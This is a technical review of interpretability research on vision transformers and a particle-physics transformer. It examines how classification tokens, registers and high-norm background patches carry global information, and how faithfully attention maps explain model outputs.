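The particle-physics network of Rai and Ganguly shows most clearly what the last layers do when they fill the classification token. The token is absent from the network's four particle layers and gathers information only in the two class-attention layers that follow. The token then goes to a linear classifier.

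Rai and Ganguly trained the network on 200,000 simulated sprays, half of them from top quarks. To find the depth at which the network's classification forms, they used two methods at each depth. One was the logit lens, which applies the network's own final normalisation and classifier. The other was a new probe for each depth, trained on 7,000 sprays and tested on 3,000 others. In the particle layers, where the token does not yet exist, they applied both methods to the average of the particle vectors.

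The scores are AUCs, so 1 means that every top-quark spray ranks above every ordinary one and 0.5 means guessing.

| Depth | Logit lens | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first particle layer | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| After particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After class-attention layer 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
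| After class-attention layer 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The probes could separate the two types almost as well after the first particle layer as at the end. This contradicts what the logit lens alone suggests, which is that the network has no useful information after the last particle layer and classifies the input in the next one, where the AUC rises from 0.111 to 0.973.

Even the logit lens result of 0.111 is a sign of information, because an AUC far below 0.5 means the ranking is consistently backwards. The ordinary spray received the higher score in about 89% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would have given an AUC of 0.889.

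#### Why the logit lens failed

The final classifier measures a vector along one particular direction, $w$. Suppose that the average vectors of top-quark and ordinary sprays differ by $u$ at some depth. Leaving the normalisation aside, the average difference in the classifier's score is then

$$w \cdot u.$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to $w$, this difference is zero even when the two types are far apart. If $u$ points partly opposite to $w$, the difference is negative and the ranking tends to be reversed. A new probe avoids the problem because it learns its own direction.

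In this network, there was little reason for $w$ and $u$ to match before the class-attention layers, because the final classifier was trained only on the classification token, never on an average of particles. That explains how the logit lens result could fall from 0.801 to 0.111 across one layer while the probe's result barely changed. Once the token exists, the classifier receives the kind of vector it was trained on, and the two methods agree to within 0.003.

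Rai and Ganguly describe what the first class-attention layer does as a "basis rotation". The term is a little too specific for this change of format, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, and this layer also takes a weighted sum over the particles and applies a feed-forward step.

#### Necessary, but not where the decision is made

The network can't work without its two class-attention layers, because the token is the same learned vector for every spray until it reaches them. If both layers added nothing, the classifier would give every spray the same score and the AUC would be 0.5. This follows from the design, so Rai and Ganguly did not need to remove the layers to establish it. A drop to 0.5 after removing them would show only that the signal has to pass through those layers, not that the network makes its decision there.

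The model separates the two types mostly before the class-attention layers. The share of pairs that a probe ranks wrongly (one minus the AUC) was 8.2% before any attention, when the probe could use only an average of separately processed particles. The first particle layer cut it to 2.9%, the other three cut it to 2.3%, and the class-attention layers left it at 2.2%. With 3,000 test sprays, the last difference is too small to mean much.

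Probes for physical properties show a similar pattern. After the first particle layer, a probe could already explain 97% of the variation in a spray's mass, and later layers did not improve on this. For a measure of whether the spray has three cores, the share explained rose more slowly, from 34% before the first particle layer to 66% after the fourth, then fell slightly in the class-attention layers. So the particle layers kept adding detail even though they had little left to gain on the main task.

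Probes can't show that the network uses the information they detect, so Rai and Ganguly also zeroed each of the sixteen attention heads in the particle layers. Across five trained copies of the network, twelve heads had a clear effect on the output, and the two most important were in the first and second layers. When they kept six chosen heads and zeroed the other ten, the network still reached an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 when intact. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, although 8 of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the chosen one. Zeroing can exaggerate a head's importance, but these results support the view that the output depends heavily on the early layers.

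The design forces this network's token to gather information late, so the experiment can't show whether a token present from the start would also gather it late. Rai and Ganguly ran the logit lens and the probes on only one of the five trained copies. Still, the example shows that a sudden rise in logit lens readings can come entirely from a change of format.

### Separate weights for the token help the patches

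The particle classifier has layers reserved for its token. A standard Vision Transformer has to process the token and the patches with the same weights, and Marouani and colleagues found that the normalisation before attention pushes the two apart. This is surprising at first, since normalisation applies the same formula to every token:

$$\text{LN}(x)_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k$$

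Here $x_k$ is the $k$th number in a token's vector, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in that vector. The network learns the scale $\gamma_k$ and the shift $\beta_k$, which are the same for every token.

The separation works because the classification token and the patches use different parts of the vector. Near the end of a large DINOv2 model, for instance, one number is large in the patches and almost zero in the classification token. The learned scales and shifts can emphasise the numbers that differ and reduce the ones that are similar. Marouani and colleagues saw the strongest separation in the first layers and near the end. Attention then makes the vectors more alike again.

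They argue that the network uses capacity for this separation that it could use to learn better features. To test this, they trained 24-layer models in which the token had some weights of its own. The depth score is the error in estimating distances, so lower is better.

| Weights of its own for the token | Extra parameters | Classification (%) | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
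| None | – | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation in every layer | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Also queries, keys and values in the first third of the layers | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Also all other weights in the first third of the layers | 33% | 85.3 | 66.1 | 1.174 |

The gains were in tasks that rely on patches, and they varied with the training method. In networks trained on labelled images, the separate weights improved most patch results for a medium-sized model but did not help a large one.

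Giving the token its own weights throughout the first half of the network improved segmentation, but doing so in the second half did not. This can be consistent with the evidence that the token gathers information late, because the patches can attend to the token from the first layer, and its early vectors can affect them even while it holds little information about the picture. Separate weights may help mainly by letting the patches attend to the token differently from how they attend to one another.

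### Does the token pass information between patches?

The token might also act as a relay. Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *FlowCut* that it collects information from all over the picture and passes it on to individual patches. If so, a token that looked unimportant to the classifier in early layers could still be important to the network.

Tong and colleagues studied the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures. In the early layers, patches attended mostly to their neighbours and to the classification token, while the token attended broadly across the image. In deeper layers, the patches and the token converged on the same few distant patches. Tong and colleagues reason that the patches had little direct access to distant parts of the picture in the early layers, so information from the token must have guided their attention in the deeper ones.

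This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Part of Tong and colleagues' analysis records only the largest source of attention for each token and omits the many smaller ones. Raghu and colleagues found that some heads in even the lowest layers of Vision Transformers attend across the whole image, so patches can exchange information directly. The patches and the token could also converge on the same places because they use the same weights. Tong and colleagues did not block the supposed relay to see whether the patches changed.

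Marouani and colleagues provide better evidence that the patches benefit from the token's presence in early layers. They trained a large model with the DINOv2 method and Touvron's design, which adds the token only at the end of the network. Classification accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.0%. Scores on tasks that use the patches also fell, from 45.7 to 43.5 for segmentation on one set of everyday scenes and from 45.6 to 43.1 for object detection. The same design had slightly improved DeiT-Small, which was trained with a different method.

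Most of the damage disappeared with an attention bias, a change to the attention mechanism that reduces high-norm patches without adding any tokens. With the bias, the late token lowered classification only from 85.4% to 85.2%. Segmentation on the same scenes fell from 46.2 to 45.3, and detection rose from 46.0 to 46.8. If the early token had mainly carried information between patches, it would be odd for the bias to make up for its absence. The early token was more likely helping to prevent the kind of disturbance that the bias also prevents.

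A direct test would be to replace the classification token's vector with its average over many images throughout the first half of a trained network. If the patches' final vectors stayed the same, the token would not be passing them anything specific to the image in those layers.

### The classification token in text models

Whether a token holds a good summary also depends on whether training required one. According to Marouani and colleagues, most pre-training methods for image models apply the training loss only to the classification token, which directly rewards a useful summary. Some methods apply the loss only to the patches, and others apply it to both.

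BERT's pre-training required much less of [CLS], which was used to predict whether one passage followed another. That takes some knowledge of the passages' topics but not a full summary of either. The vectors at the words were trained to predict missing words, so they had to reflect the words and their context. Before any further training, the average of these word vectors is therefore a more natural choice than the [CLS] vector for comparing the meanings of sentences.

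Further training can change this, because it improves whichever summary is used to compute the loss. Training an encoder to compare sentences encourages it to put their meaning in [CLS] if the comparison uses that token, or to spread the meaning across the words if the comparison uses an average. Likewise, if a newer text encoder is pre-trained only to fill in missing words, nothing requires its classification token to summarise the text until a later stage of training uses that token. Raghu and colleagues' results for images suggest the same, since in the last layers their models did best when the classifier read the summary used in training.

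## Does the classification token's attention map show what the output was built from?

The classification token's attention map mostly shows what the output was built from in small image models, at least for the last layer. It often doesn't in the largest models, because much of the token's final vector comes from registers or from the token's own earlier vector, and neither appears in the map.

An attention map is a heat map that colours each patch of the picture by the weight the classification token gives it, usually in the last layer and averaged over the heads. People use such maps to argue, for instance, that a model recognised a bird by its body and not by the branch under it. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can explain outputs in general, but this use of the maps also requires the more specific assumption that the token's output is an average of patch features,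 weighted by attention. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption.

In a model with registers, the token's attention output has two parts (leaving aside its attention to itself):

$$o = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{p} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{r}$$

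The map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the patch sum $p$. Suppose a picture has three patches, the model has one register, and each value vector has two numbers.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird patch | 0.18 | (1, 0) | (0.18, 0) |
| Branch patch | 0.01 | (0.5, 0) | (0.005, 0) |
| Sky patch | 0.01 | (0.5, 0) | (0.005, 0) |
| Register | 0.80 | (0, 3) | (0, 2.4) |

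The patch sum is (0.19, 0) and the output is (0.19, 2.4), so their cosine similarity is only 0.08. The map still looks good because 90% of the weight on patches falls on the bird.

This matters more if the register's contribution changes from picture to picture, because the map may then leave out most of what distinguishes one picture from another. If the register adds (0, 2.4) every time, all the differences between pictures come from the patches, and a classifier can ignore the second number. Testing the assumption therefore requires comparing many pictures.

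### Larger models take more from registers

Lappe and Giese tested the four published sizes of DINOv2 with registers, which have 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Using everyday photographs from the COCO collection, they measured how the classification token divides its last-layer attention between patches and registers. In the two smaller models the token attended mostly to patches, and in the two larger ones it gave more weight to registers. In the largest model the division varied widely between images, and for some the token gave the patches almost no attention.

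A large weight can still move little, so Lappe and Giese also restricted the last layer. They set the token's attention to either the registers or the patches to zero and computed its attention output from the rest. They then compared the restricted outputs with the full ones using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors treat the same pairs of images as similar. Let each row of $X$ be the full output for one image, and each row of $Y$ the restricted output, after subtracting the average over images from both. Then

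$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}.$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ compares two images, and a CKA of 1 means that the two outputs being compared have matching patterns of similarity between images. In the two smaller models, the output computed from patches alone matched the full output almost perfectly. The match weakened with model size, and in the largest model the output from registers alone was closer to the full output than the output from patches alone was.

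Writing the full output as $X = X_p + X_r$, for patches and registers, makes clear what the map leaves out:

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

A map over the patches can help to explain only the first term.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output for one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then gave it restricted outputs for one new image per category and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its top five. With patches alone, it did poorly in the two larger models. They conclude that the category information doesn't come from the patch features. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the classifier was trained only on full outputs, and patch sums may hold the category in a form that it can't use. The logit lens failed for a similar reason in the particle classifier. A classifier trained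 on the patch sums would be a fairer test.

In Lappe and Giese's most striking example, the largest model with registers produces a much cleaner map for an image than the version without them. Yet the cosine similarity between the patch sum and the full attention output is −0.0092, so the two are almost exactly perpendicular. Since the output is $p + r$, a cosine just below zero means that the register sum slightly more than cancels the patch sum along the patch sum's own direction. They note that the mismatch is smaller for other images. The cosine also includes the effect of anything the registers add to every image alike, which CKA removes by subtracting the average, so the CKA comparison across many images is better evidence.

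#### Do the registers hold anything about the image?

If the registers' contribution were the same for every image, the patch map would be more informative than these results suggest. At first sight the registers look constant, because in the second-to-last layer of the largest model, the register with the longest vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images.

Lappe and Giese found that a few very large numbers in that vector produce the similarity. For example, (1000, 1, 2) and (1000, 2, −1) have a cosine similarity above 0.99999, although their last two numbers are very different. The normalisation before attention shrinks the very large numbers, and the matrices that compute keys and values can give them little weight. The registers can therefore pass on information about the image despite their high cosine similarity.

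That shows only that they can. When Parodi, Matelsky and Segado replaced the registers with an average over many images, classification hardly changed, but their models had about 21 million and 86 million parameters. Lappe and Giese found that patches alone reproduce the output at those sizes, so the two findings are consistent. Running the same replacement in the last layer of the 1.1-billion-parameter model would help settle the question. It would also test another explanation for the CKA result. The registers' share of attention varies a lot between images in that model, so even registers with constant content would contribute a varying amount.

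### An output that is nearly finished before the last layer

A model without registers can depart from the assumption too. Since attention only adds to the classification token's vector, the vector after the last attention step in such a model is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\text{cls}} v_{\text{cls}}.$$

The term $x_{\text{old}}$ arrives through the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past each layer. It has no attention weight, so it can't appear on any attention map. If earlier layers have already built the summary, the last layer has little left to add from the patches.

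Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch sum and $x_{\text{old}}$ in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but $x_{\text{old}}$ dominated in the largest. They also compared the classification token's vector at each layer with its final vector. The similarity jumped at the last layer in the three smaller models, but in the largest it rose gradually and was already high one layer earlier. The patch sum again failed to reproduce the output in the larger models, as measured by CKA.

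Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have more capacity than the training task requires, so they solve it before the last layer and store the result. They may store it in a few background patches, the registers or the classification token itself. If so, adding registers moves the stored result out of the picture area, which makes the attention map cleaner but no better at showing what the output was built from.

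Lappe and Giese advise that future models leave out both the registers and the early classification token, and use training penalties that keep individual patches from being used for storage. The class-attention design of Touvron and colleagues comes close to this, since its classification token joins only for the last two layers. But that design may hurt performance, since it lowered the scores of the large model that Marouani and colleagues trained with the DINOv2 method. Lappe and Giese acknowledge that nobody has compared otherwise similar models with and without a reliable patch map, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

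The output still depends on the patches, because whatever the registers and the classification token hold about a picture came from its patches in earlier layers. A last-layer map doesn't show those earlier transfers. Even a faithful map would identify positions in the sequence, not necessarily regions of the picture, because by the last layer each patch's vector also contains information from other patches.

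### A map on the object can still misreport the output

Users often judge an attention map by whether it falls on the main object. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, measured this as the share of the classification token's last-layer attention inside hand-drawn boxes around objects. Among models trained on images alone, the smallest model in each of five families did best. On photographs of birds, the share was 76.7% for the smallest DINOv3 model and 57.7% for the largest, which has about 320 times as many parameters. The larger models located objects better in earlier layers than in the last, which is consistent with their finishing the summary early.

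The pattern didn't hold for models trained on images with captions. Two such models had the same architecture and training method but different training data. One put its highest attention weight inside the box for 81.5% of the bird photographs, and the other did so for 17.2%.

Rammohan and colleagues used the size effect by cropping each image around a small model's attention peaks and passing the crops to a large model. With the large model fixed, results on all five of their test sets got worse as the model that chose the crops got bigger. Small models' maps are thus better for finding objects. That doesn't establish that they show what the output was built from, because a faithful map would highlight the branch if the classifier relied on it.

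### Patches that resemble the classification token

Some maps use similarity instead of attention weights. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and that of the classification token. Their measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. They compared transformers with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on ImageNet images with a single marked object.

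| Training | ResNet | Transformer | Transformer with registers | Transformer with selective pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| Images alone (DINO) | 71.1 | 44.5 | – | 69.7 |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 50.1 |

In most images, the patch most similar to the transformer's classification token was in the background. Registers removed the high-norm patches but made the scores slightly worse, so high-norm patches can't be the main cause. The gap between transformers and ResNets is harder to interpret because a ResNet's summary is the average of its local vectors and is bound to resemble them somewhat, whereas a classification token has its own vector.

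Shi and colleagues then covered patches of the input image and ran a label-trained transformer again. When they covered more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, accuracy did not fall, and in one case it rose by 1.2%. When they covered 70% of the patches, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, accuracy fell by as much as 60%, so the model evidently needed the patches that least resembled its summary.

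The proposed cause is "lazy aggregation". Image-level labels don't specify where the object is, and global attention lets every patch take in information from the whole image. Background patches are plentiful, so the network learns to spread information about the object into them and use them to represent the whole image. The pattern starts early in training. A transformer's Point-in-Box score stayed between about 42% and 44% while it learned to classify.

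To test the role of global attention, Shi and colleagues trained small transformers in which some layers could attend only within small windows.

| Layers limited to windows | Classification (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| Four | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

In another model, larger patches reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10% and had a similar effect. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, and classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. These results are good evidence that global attention helps background patches resemble the summary, since a patch that can draw only on its neighbours has to represent its surroundings. But neither experiment measured what information the classification token received from those patches.

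### Resembling the token is not the same as being read by it

The scores measure how similar the classification token's vector is to each patch's vector after the last layer, when the token has finished taking in information. Shi and colleagues describe them as revealing where the token "looks", but a background patch may resemble the token even if the token took no information from it. Both may have taken information from the bird, or the patch may have taken information from the token.

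The network computes queries and keys after normalisation, so attention also compares different vectors from the ones used in the score. Marouani and colleagues found that normalisation separates the classification token from the patches. It brings the average similarity between them close to zero, or well below zero in the original DINOv2 and in a label-trained model. A patch can therefore resemble the token in the residual stream but not in the comparison that sets its attention weight.

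The covering experiment doesn't settle this question, because it changed the picture rather than the token's access to particular patches. After Shi and colleagues covered the high-scoring patches, the network recomputed every vector, and other patches could have taken over whatever role the covered ones had. The result is equally consistent with the token normally reading information about the object from background patches and with it never reading those patches.

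Direct measurements of what the classification token takes in give a different result, at least for CLIP. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) isolated the vector that each patch adds to the token through attention, which is the patch's value multiplied by its attention weight and then by the output matrix. CLIP learns to place images and captions in a shared space, so they could compare each vector with the name of an object in the image. They then checked whether the best-matching patch lay on that object.

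| Vector compared with the object's name | Smaller CLIP model (%) | Larger CLIP model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch's final vector | 19.9 | 14.0 |
| Patch's value in the last layer, without the weight | 21.8 | 26.4 |
| Patch's contribution to the token in the last layer | 65.7 | 68.9 |

CLIP seems to place objects in the background when judged by the patches' final vectors. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) similarly reports that words for an object have low similarity to the patches that contain it. But the contributions that best match the object's name come mostly from the object's own patches.

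The skip connection accounts for much of the difference. In the smaller model, the update that attention adds to each patch in the last layer pointed to the right place 48.9% of the time, but the sum of that update and the patch's existing vector did so only 19.2% of the time. A similarity map therefore partly reflects what a patch accumulated in earlier layers, whether or not the classification token uses it.

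These results don't refute lazy aggregation. Liu and colleagues compared patches with the object's name, not with the classification token, and they located the best match but didn't measure the total the token took from the background. Most of their measurements also concern the last few layers. A more direct test would leave the image intact and, inside the network, block the token's attention to the highest-scoring patches. Lu and colleagues came close to this by replacing CLIP's high-norm patches and their potential substitutes. Accuracy rose slightly, so apparently the token was taking information from those patches, but that information wasn't needed.

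### Pooling that makes the assumption true

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to replace the classification token's usual output with an average over selected patches. They treat the numbers in each patch's final vector as a signal and smooth it by damping its high frequencies. A number gets a high score if its smoothed value is large and close to the original. For each position in the vector, they average the original numbers from the *K* patches with the highest scores. They expect foreground patches to vary less along the vector because their meaning is more uniform.

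The order of the numbers in a transformer's vectors is normally arbitrary, so it isn't obvious why smoothness along that order should mark the foreground. But the network trains with the rule in place and can adapt to it. With the rule, Point-in-Box rose by 10 to 25 points, and the high-norm patches disappeared. Shi and colleagues also used the larger CLIP model to label regions by comparing patches with category names, and its score on one standard set of photographs rose from 17.1 to 72.4.

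They trained CLIP models with 196 patches and different ways of producing the summary, and their comparisons suggest that selecting patches matters more than smoothing.

| Summary | Classification (%) | Segmentation, first set | Segmentation, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Largest value at each position | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| Selective pooling, *K* = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
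| Selective pooling, *K* = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| Average of all patches (*K* = 196) | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Taking the largest value at each position, without smoothing, produced most of the gain on the first set, while averaging every patch produced very little of it.

Selective pooling also makes the patch integration assumption true by construction, because the summary contains only patch features, with no register sum or earlier token vector. Counting how often the method selects each patch shows exactly where the summary's values came from. After training, the most-selected patches lay mainly on the object. But this result describes the new network and can't show that the classification token in an ordinary network had been taking information from the background.

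Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, objects that a hand-made selection rule may constrain training too much, and that Point-in-Box is a poor measure of the quality of patch features. In a small DINO model, the early layers had higher Point-in-Box scores than the later ones but did much worse at segmentation. Su replaced softmax in every layer with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. This raised the segmentation score on one dataset from 42.8 to 48.8 and classification accuracy from 69.5% to 70.1%. Adding four registers instead raised the segmentation score to 44.3. Su tested only one small architecture and did not check how much the results vary between training runs. Exact zeros would also make attention maps easier to read, since a patch with zero weight contributes nothing through that head in that layer.

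## Why do image models store global information in background patches, and do registers take over that job?

Some image models overwrite a few background patches with information about the whole picture, probably because those patches repeat what their neighbours show and the training loss rarely depends on each one describing its own part. When designers add registers, the long vectors and most of the global information move from the patches to the registers. Small and medium-sized models don't seem to need the picture-specific information in the registers, but the largest ones may.

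### Patches that lose their own content

Darcet and colleagues noticed the problem because DINOv2 did badly with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, although its predecessor DINO had done well. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patches had final vectors of length under 100, but 2.37% had vectors longer than 150. The long vectors first stood out around layer 15. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

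These patches already closely resembled their four neighbours before the first layer, so the redundancy was in the picture itself. To test what information the patches held at the end, the team trained linear probes on their final vectors. The category probes used one randomly chosen patch from each picture.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
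| Own position, average distance from the truth | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Own pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

Every patch receives its position before the first layer, so the poor position scores mean that the network overwrote that information. High-norm patches also occur more often near the border of the picture, which could have helped the position probe, but it still scored poorly.

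The classification results are most striking for similar categories, such as types of aircraft. One high-norm patch, usually from plain background, was enough to identify the type of aircraft in 79.1% of pictures. On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between high-norm and ordinary patches was only 3 percentage points, though later teams, who chose patches and pictures differently, found gaps of 18 points in the same model and 11 in the next smaller one.

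Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. Their probes support only the claim about storage. Testing whether the network retrieves anything from these patches would require interventions.

### What adding registers changed

Darcet and colleagues then trained three models with and without four registers: DeiT-III (trained on category labels), OpenCLIP (images with captions) and DINOv2 (images alone). Adding the registers removed the long vectors from the patches in all three models. DINOv2's segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9 and its classification accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%, while the other two models hardly changed on either task.

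Registers changed object discovery with LOST much more. On one standard set of photographs, they raised the share of correctly located objects from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The team used OpenCLIP's value vectors for this test, and the matrix that computes them seemed to filter out the unusual patches even without registers. So in OpenCLIP, a patch could draw a lot of attention but pass on little of what made its vector long.

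The best evidence that registers take over this job is a smaller comparison on the aircraft pictures. A probe was right 73.3% of the time on a high-norm patch in a model without registers, and 71.1% of the time on the register in a model with one. Probes on ordinary patches were right 15.5% of the time without the register and 14.5% with it, and they predicted the patches' positions about equally well in both cases. So the register took over the information that the high-norm patches had held, and the other patches changed little.

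One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps. Adding more kept improving ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that registers also do something else.

### Which findings hold in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these tests on more models. They found that the link between model size and high-norm patches held only for DINOv2. Small DeiT-III and base-size OpenCLIP models also had high-norm patches, and the base OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger version. Darcet and colleagues had already seen artifacts in base-size models of both families.

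Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish patches with unusually long final vectors from patches that receive unusually high attention from the classification token, two groups that the original study treated as one. In the large DINOv2 model, which has 300 million parameters, they found patches that dominated the attention map but did not have long final vectors.

Part of this mismatch may come from where they measured. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the longest patch vectors in the large DINOv2 model shrink in the last layer. Attention in that layer uses the vectors that enter it, before they shrink, so the patches that dominate the map could have had long vectors one layer earlier. Either way, screening patches by the length of their final vectors will miss some that strongly attract attention.

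The finding about global content held up well when Baxevanakis and colleagues probed the longest 2% of vectors in each model for the ImageNet category.

| Model | Classification token (%) | Ordinary patch (%) | High-norm patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT-III, medium | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

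The small DINOv2 model serves as a control because it has no separate group of long vectors. Its longest 2% are ordinary patches, and they performed barely better than the rest.

The evidence that these patches lose their local content is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. In all four models, probes recovered the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately than those of ordinary patches. The loss of position information was clear only in the giant DINOv2 model, where probes correctly located 45.5% of ordinary patches but only 7.6% of high-norm ones. In OpenCLIP, probes located high-norm patches correctly slightly more often than ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), but the average error was larger for high-norm patches.

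The pattern also depends on the architecture. In PVT, a transformer that reduces image resolution in stages, high-norm tokens predicted the category less accurately than ordinary ones (63.5% against 69.3%).

If registers collect global information, a classifier might perform better with them as input. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three combinations of vectors from DINOv2 models with registers.

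| Input to the classifier | Small (%) | Base (%) | Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token and patch average | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| The same plus four registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| Patch average and four registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding the registers made no real difference, so any category information they hold seems to duplicate what the classifier already had. In the large model, registers could replace the classification token with almost no loss. The registers may not be the reason for this, because the comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only the patch average.

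### A few neurons create the long vectors

Jiang and colleagues traced how the high-norm patches form, mainly in a base-size OpenCLIP model with twelve layers. The vectors became long in the feed-forward part of one layer, and the classification token's attention to them rose just afterwards. The feed-forward part updates each token's vector $x$ by

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_n m_n(x)\, w_n,$$

where $m_n(x)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ at that token and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion to its activity. At the high-norm patches, fewer than ten neurons in that layer had very high activity. Their activity maps matched the positions of the high-norm patches almost exactly.

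To show that such neurons cause the long vectors, Jiang and colleagues moved their activity around inside the trained network:

1. They ran the model on many images and averaged each neuron's activity at the high-norm patches, looking only at layers up to the point where the long vectors form.
2. They kept the neurons with the highest averages, which they call register neurons. They used 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2 model.
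3. On a new image, they found each register neuron's highest activity at any token and copied it to a token of their choice.
4. They set that neuron's activity to zero at all other tokens.

The chosen token then had a long vector and received the classification token's attention, and the original patches no longer had either. Random neurons had no such effect, even when Jiang and colleagues gave them the register neurons' high activity. The effect therefore depends on the neurons' directions $w_n$ as well as on how active they are. The register neurons' directions have unusually large values in the same few coordinates.

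Jiang and colleagues took a model trained without registers, added a token of zeros outside the image, and moved the activity from the image patches to that token. This gave the model a register at run time with no further training. They compared the result with a DINOv2 model trained separately with four registers.

| Large DINOv2 model | No registers | Trained registers | Run-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
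| ImageNet classification (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

The run-time register produced nearly all the benefit of trained registers. Trained registers did slightly better in classification, but that may just reflect a different training run. As in the original study, OpenCLIP gained almost nothing in object discovery.

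A probe on the run-time register identified the ImageNet category 84.5% of the time, the same as a probe on a high-norm patch and better than one on a patch from the centre of the picture (73.3%). The register started as zeros and received only the activity of a few neurons, so nearly everything it held about the picture must have come through attention in later layers. Once a token has a high norm, it evidently accumulates global information, whatever it started with.

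Moving the activity onto a patch also wipes out that patch's own content. CLIP models can misclassify an object that has another object's name written on it. On about 1,000 such pictures, the written word misled the model 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues turned the patches under the writing into high-norm patches, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%). This shows that later layers lose access to the local information, which the probes for position and pixels did not show.

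#### Does OpenCLIP need the stored content?

Setting the register neurons' activity to zero everywhere, with no replacement, lowered the base OpenCLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The model clearly needs something from its high-norm patches. To see whether it needs their content, Jiang and colleagues left the neurons off and gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which were the same for every image. In the notation used earlier, the head's output becomes

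$$h_i = W_O\,\frac{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j + e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}\,v'}{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d} + e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}}.$$

Setting $k'$ and $v'$ to the average key and value of a run-time register over 1,000 images restored accuracy to exactly 71.3%, with no long vectors in the network.

For classification, then, a constant works just as well as the high-norm patches in this model. The patches do seem to hold information about the category, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found it when they probed an OpenCLIP model of the same size. Jiang and colleagues take the result as support for Sun and colleagues' 2024 claim that registers mainly act as a fixed bias in attention. The constant's effect can still vary somewhat between images, because the query $q_i$ depends on the image and determines how much weight the constant value gets.

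### Why background patches?

The register neurons explain how the long vectors arise, but not why training produces such neurons. Darcet and colleagues point to the training task, because they found no artifacts in masked autoencoders, which are image models trained only to fill in hidden patches, not to summarise the picture.

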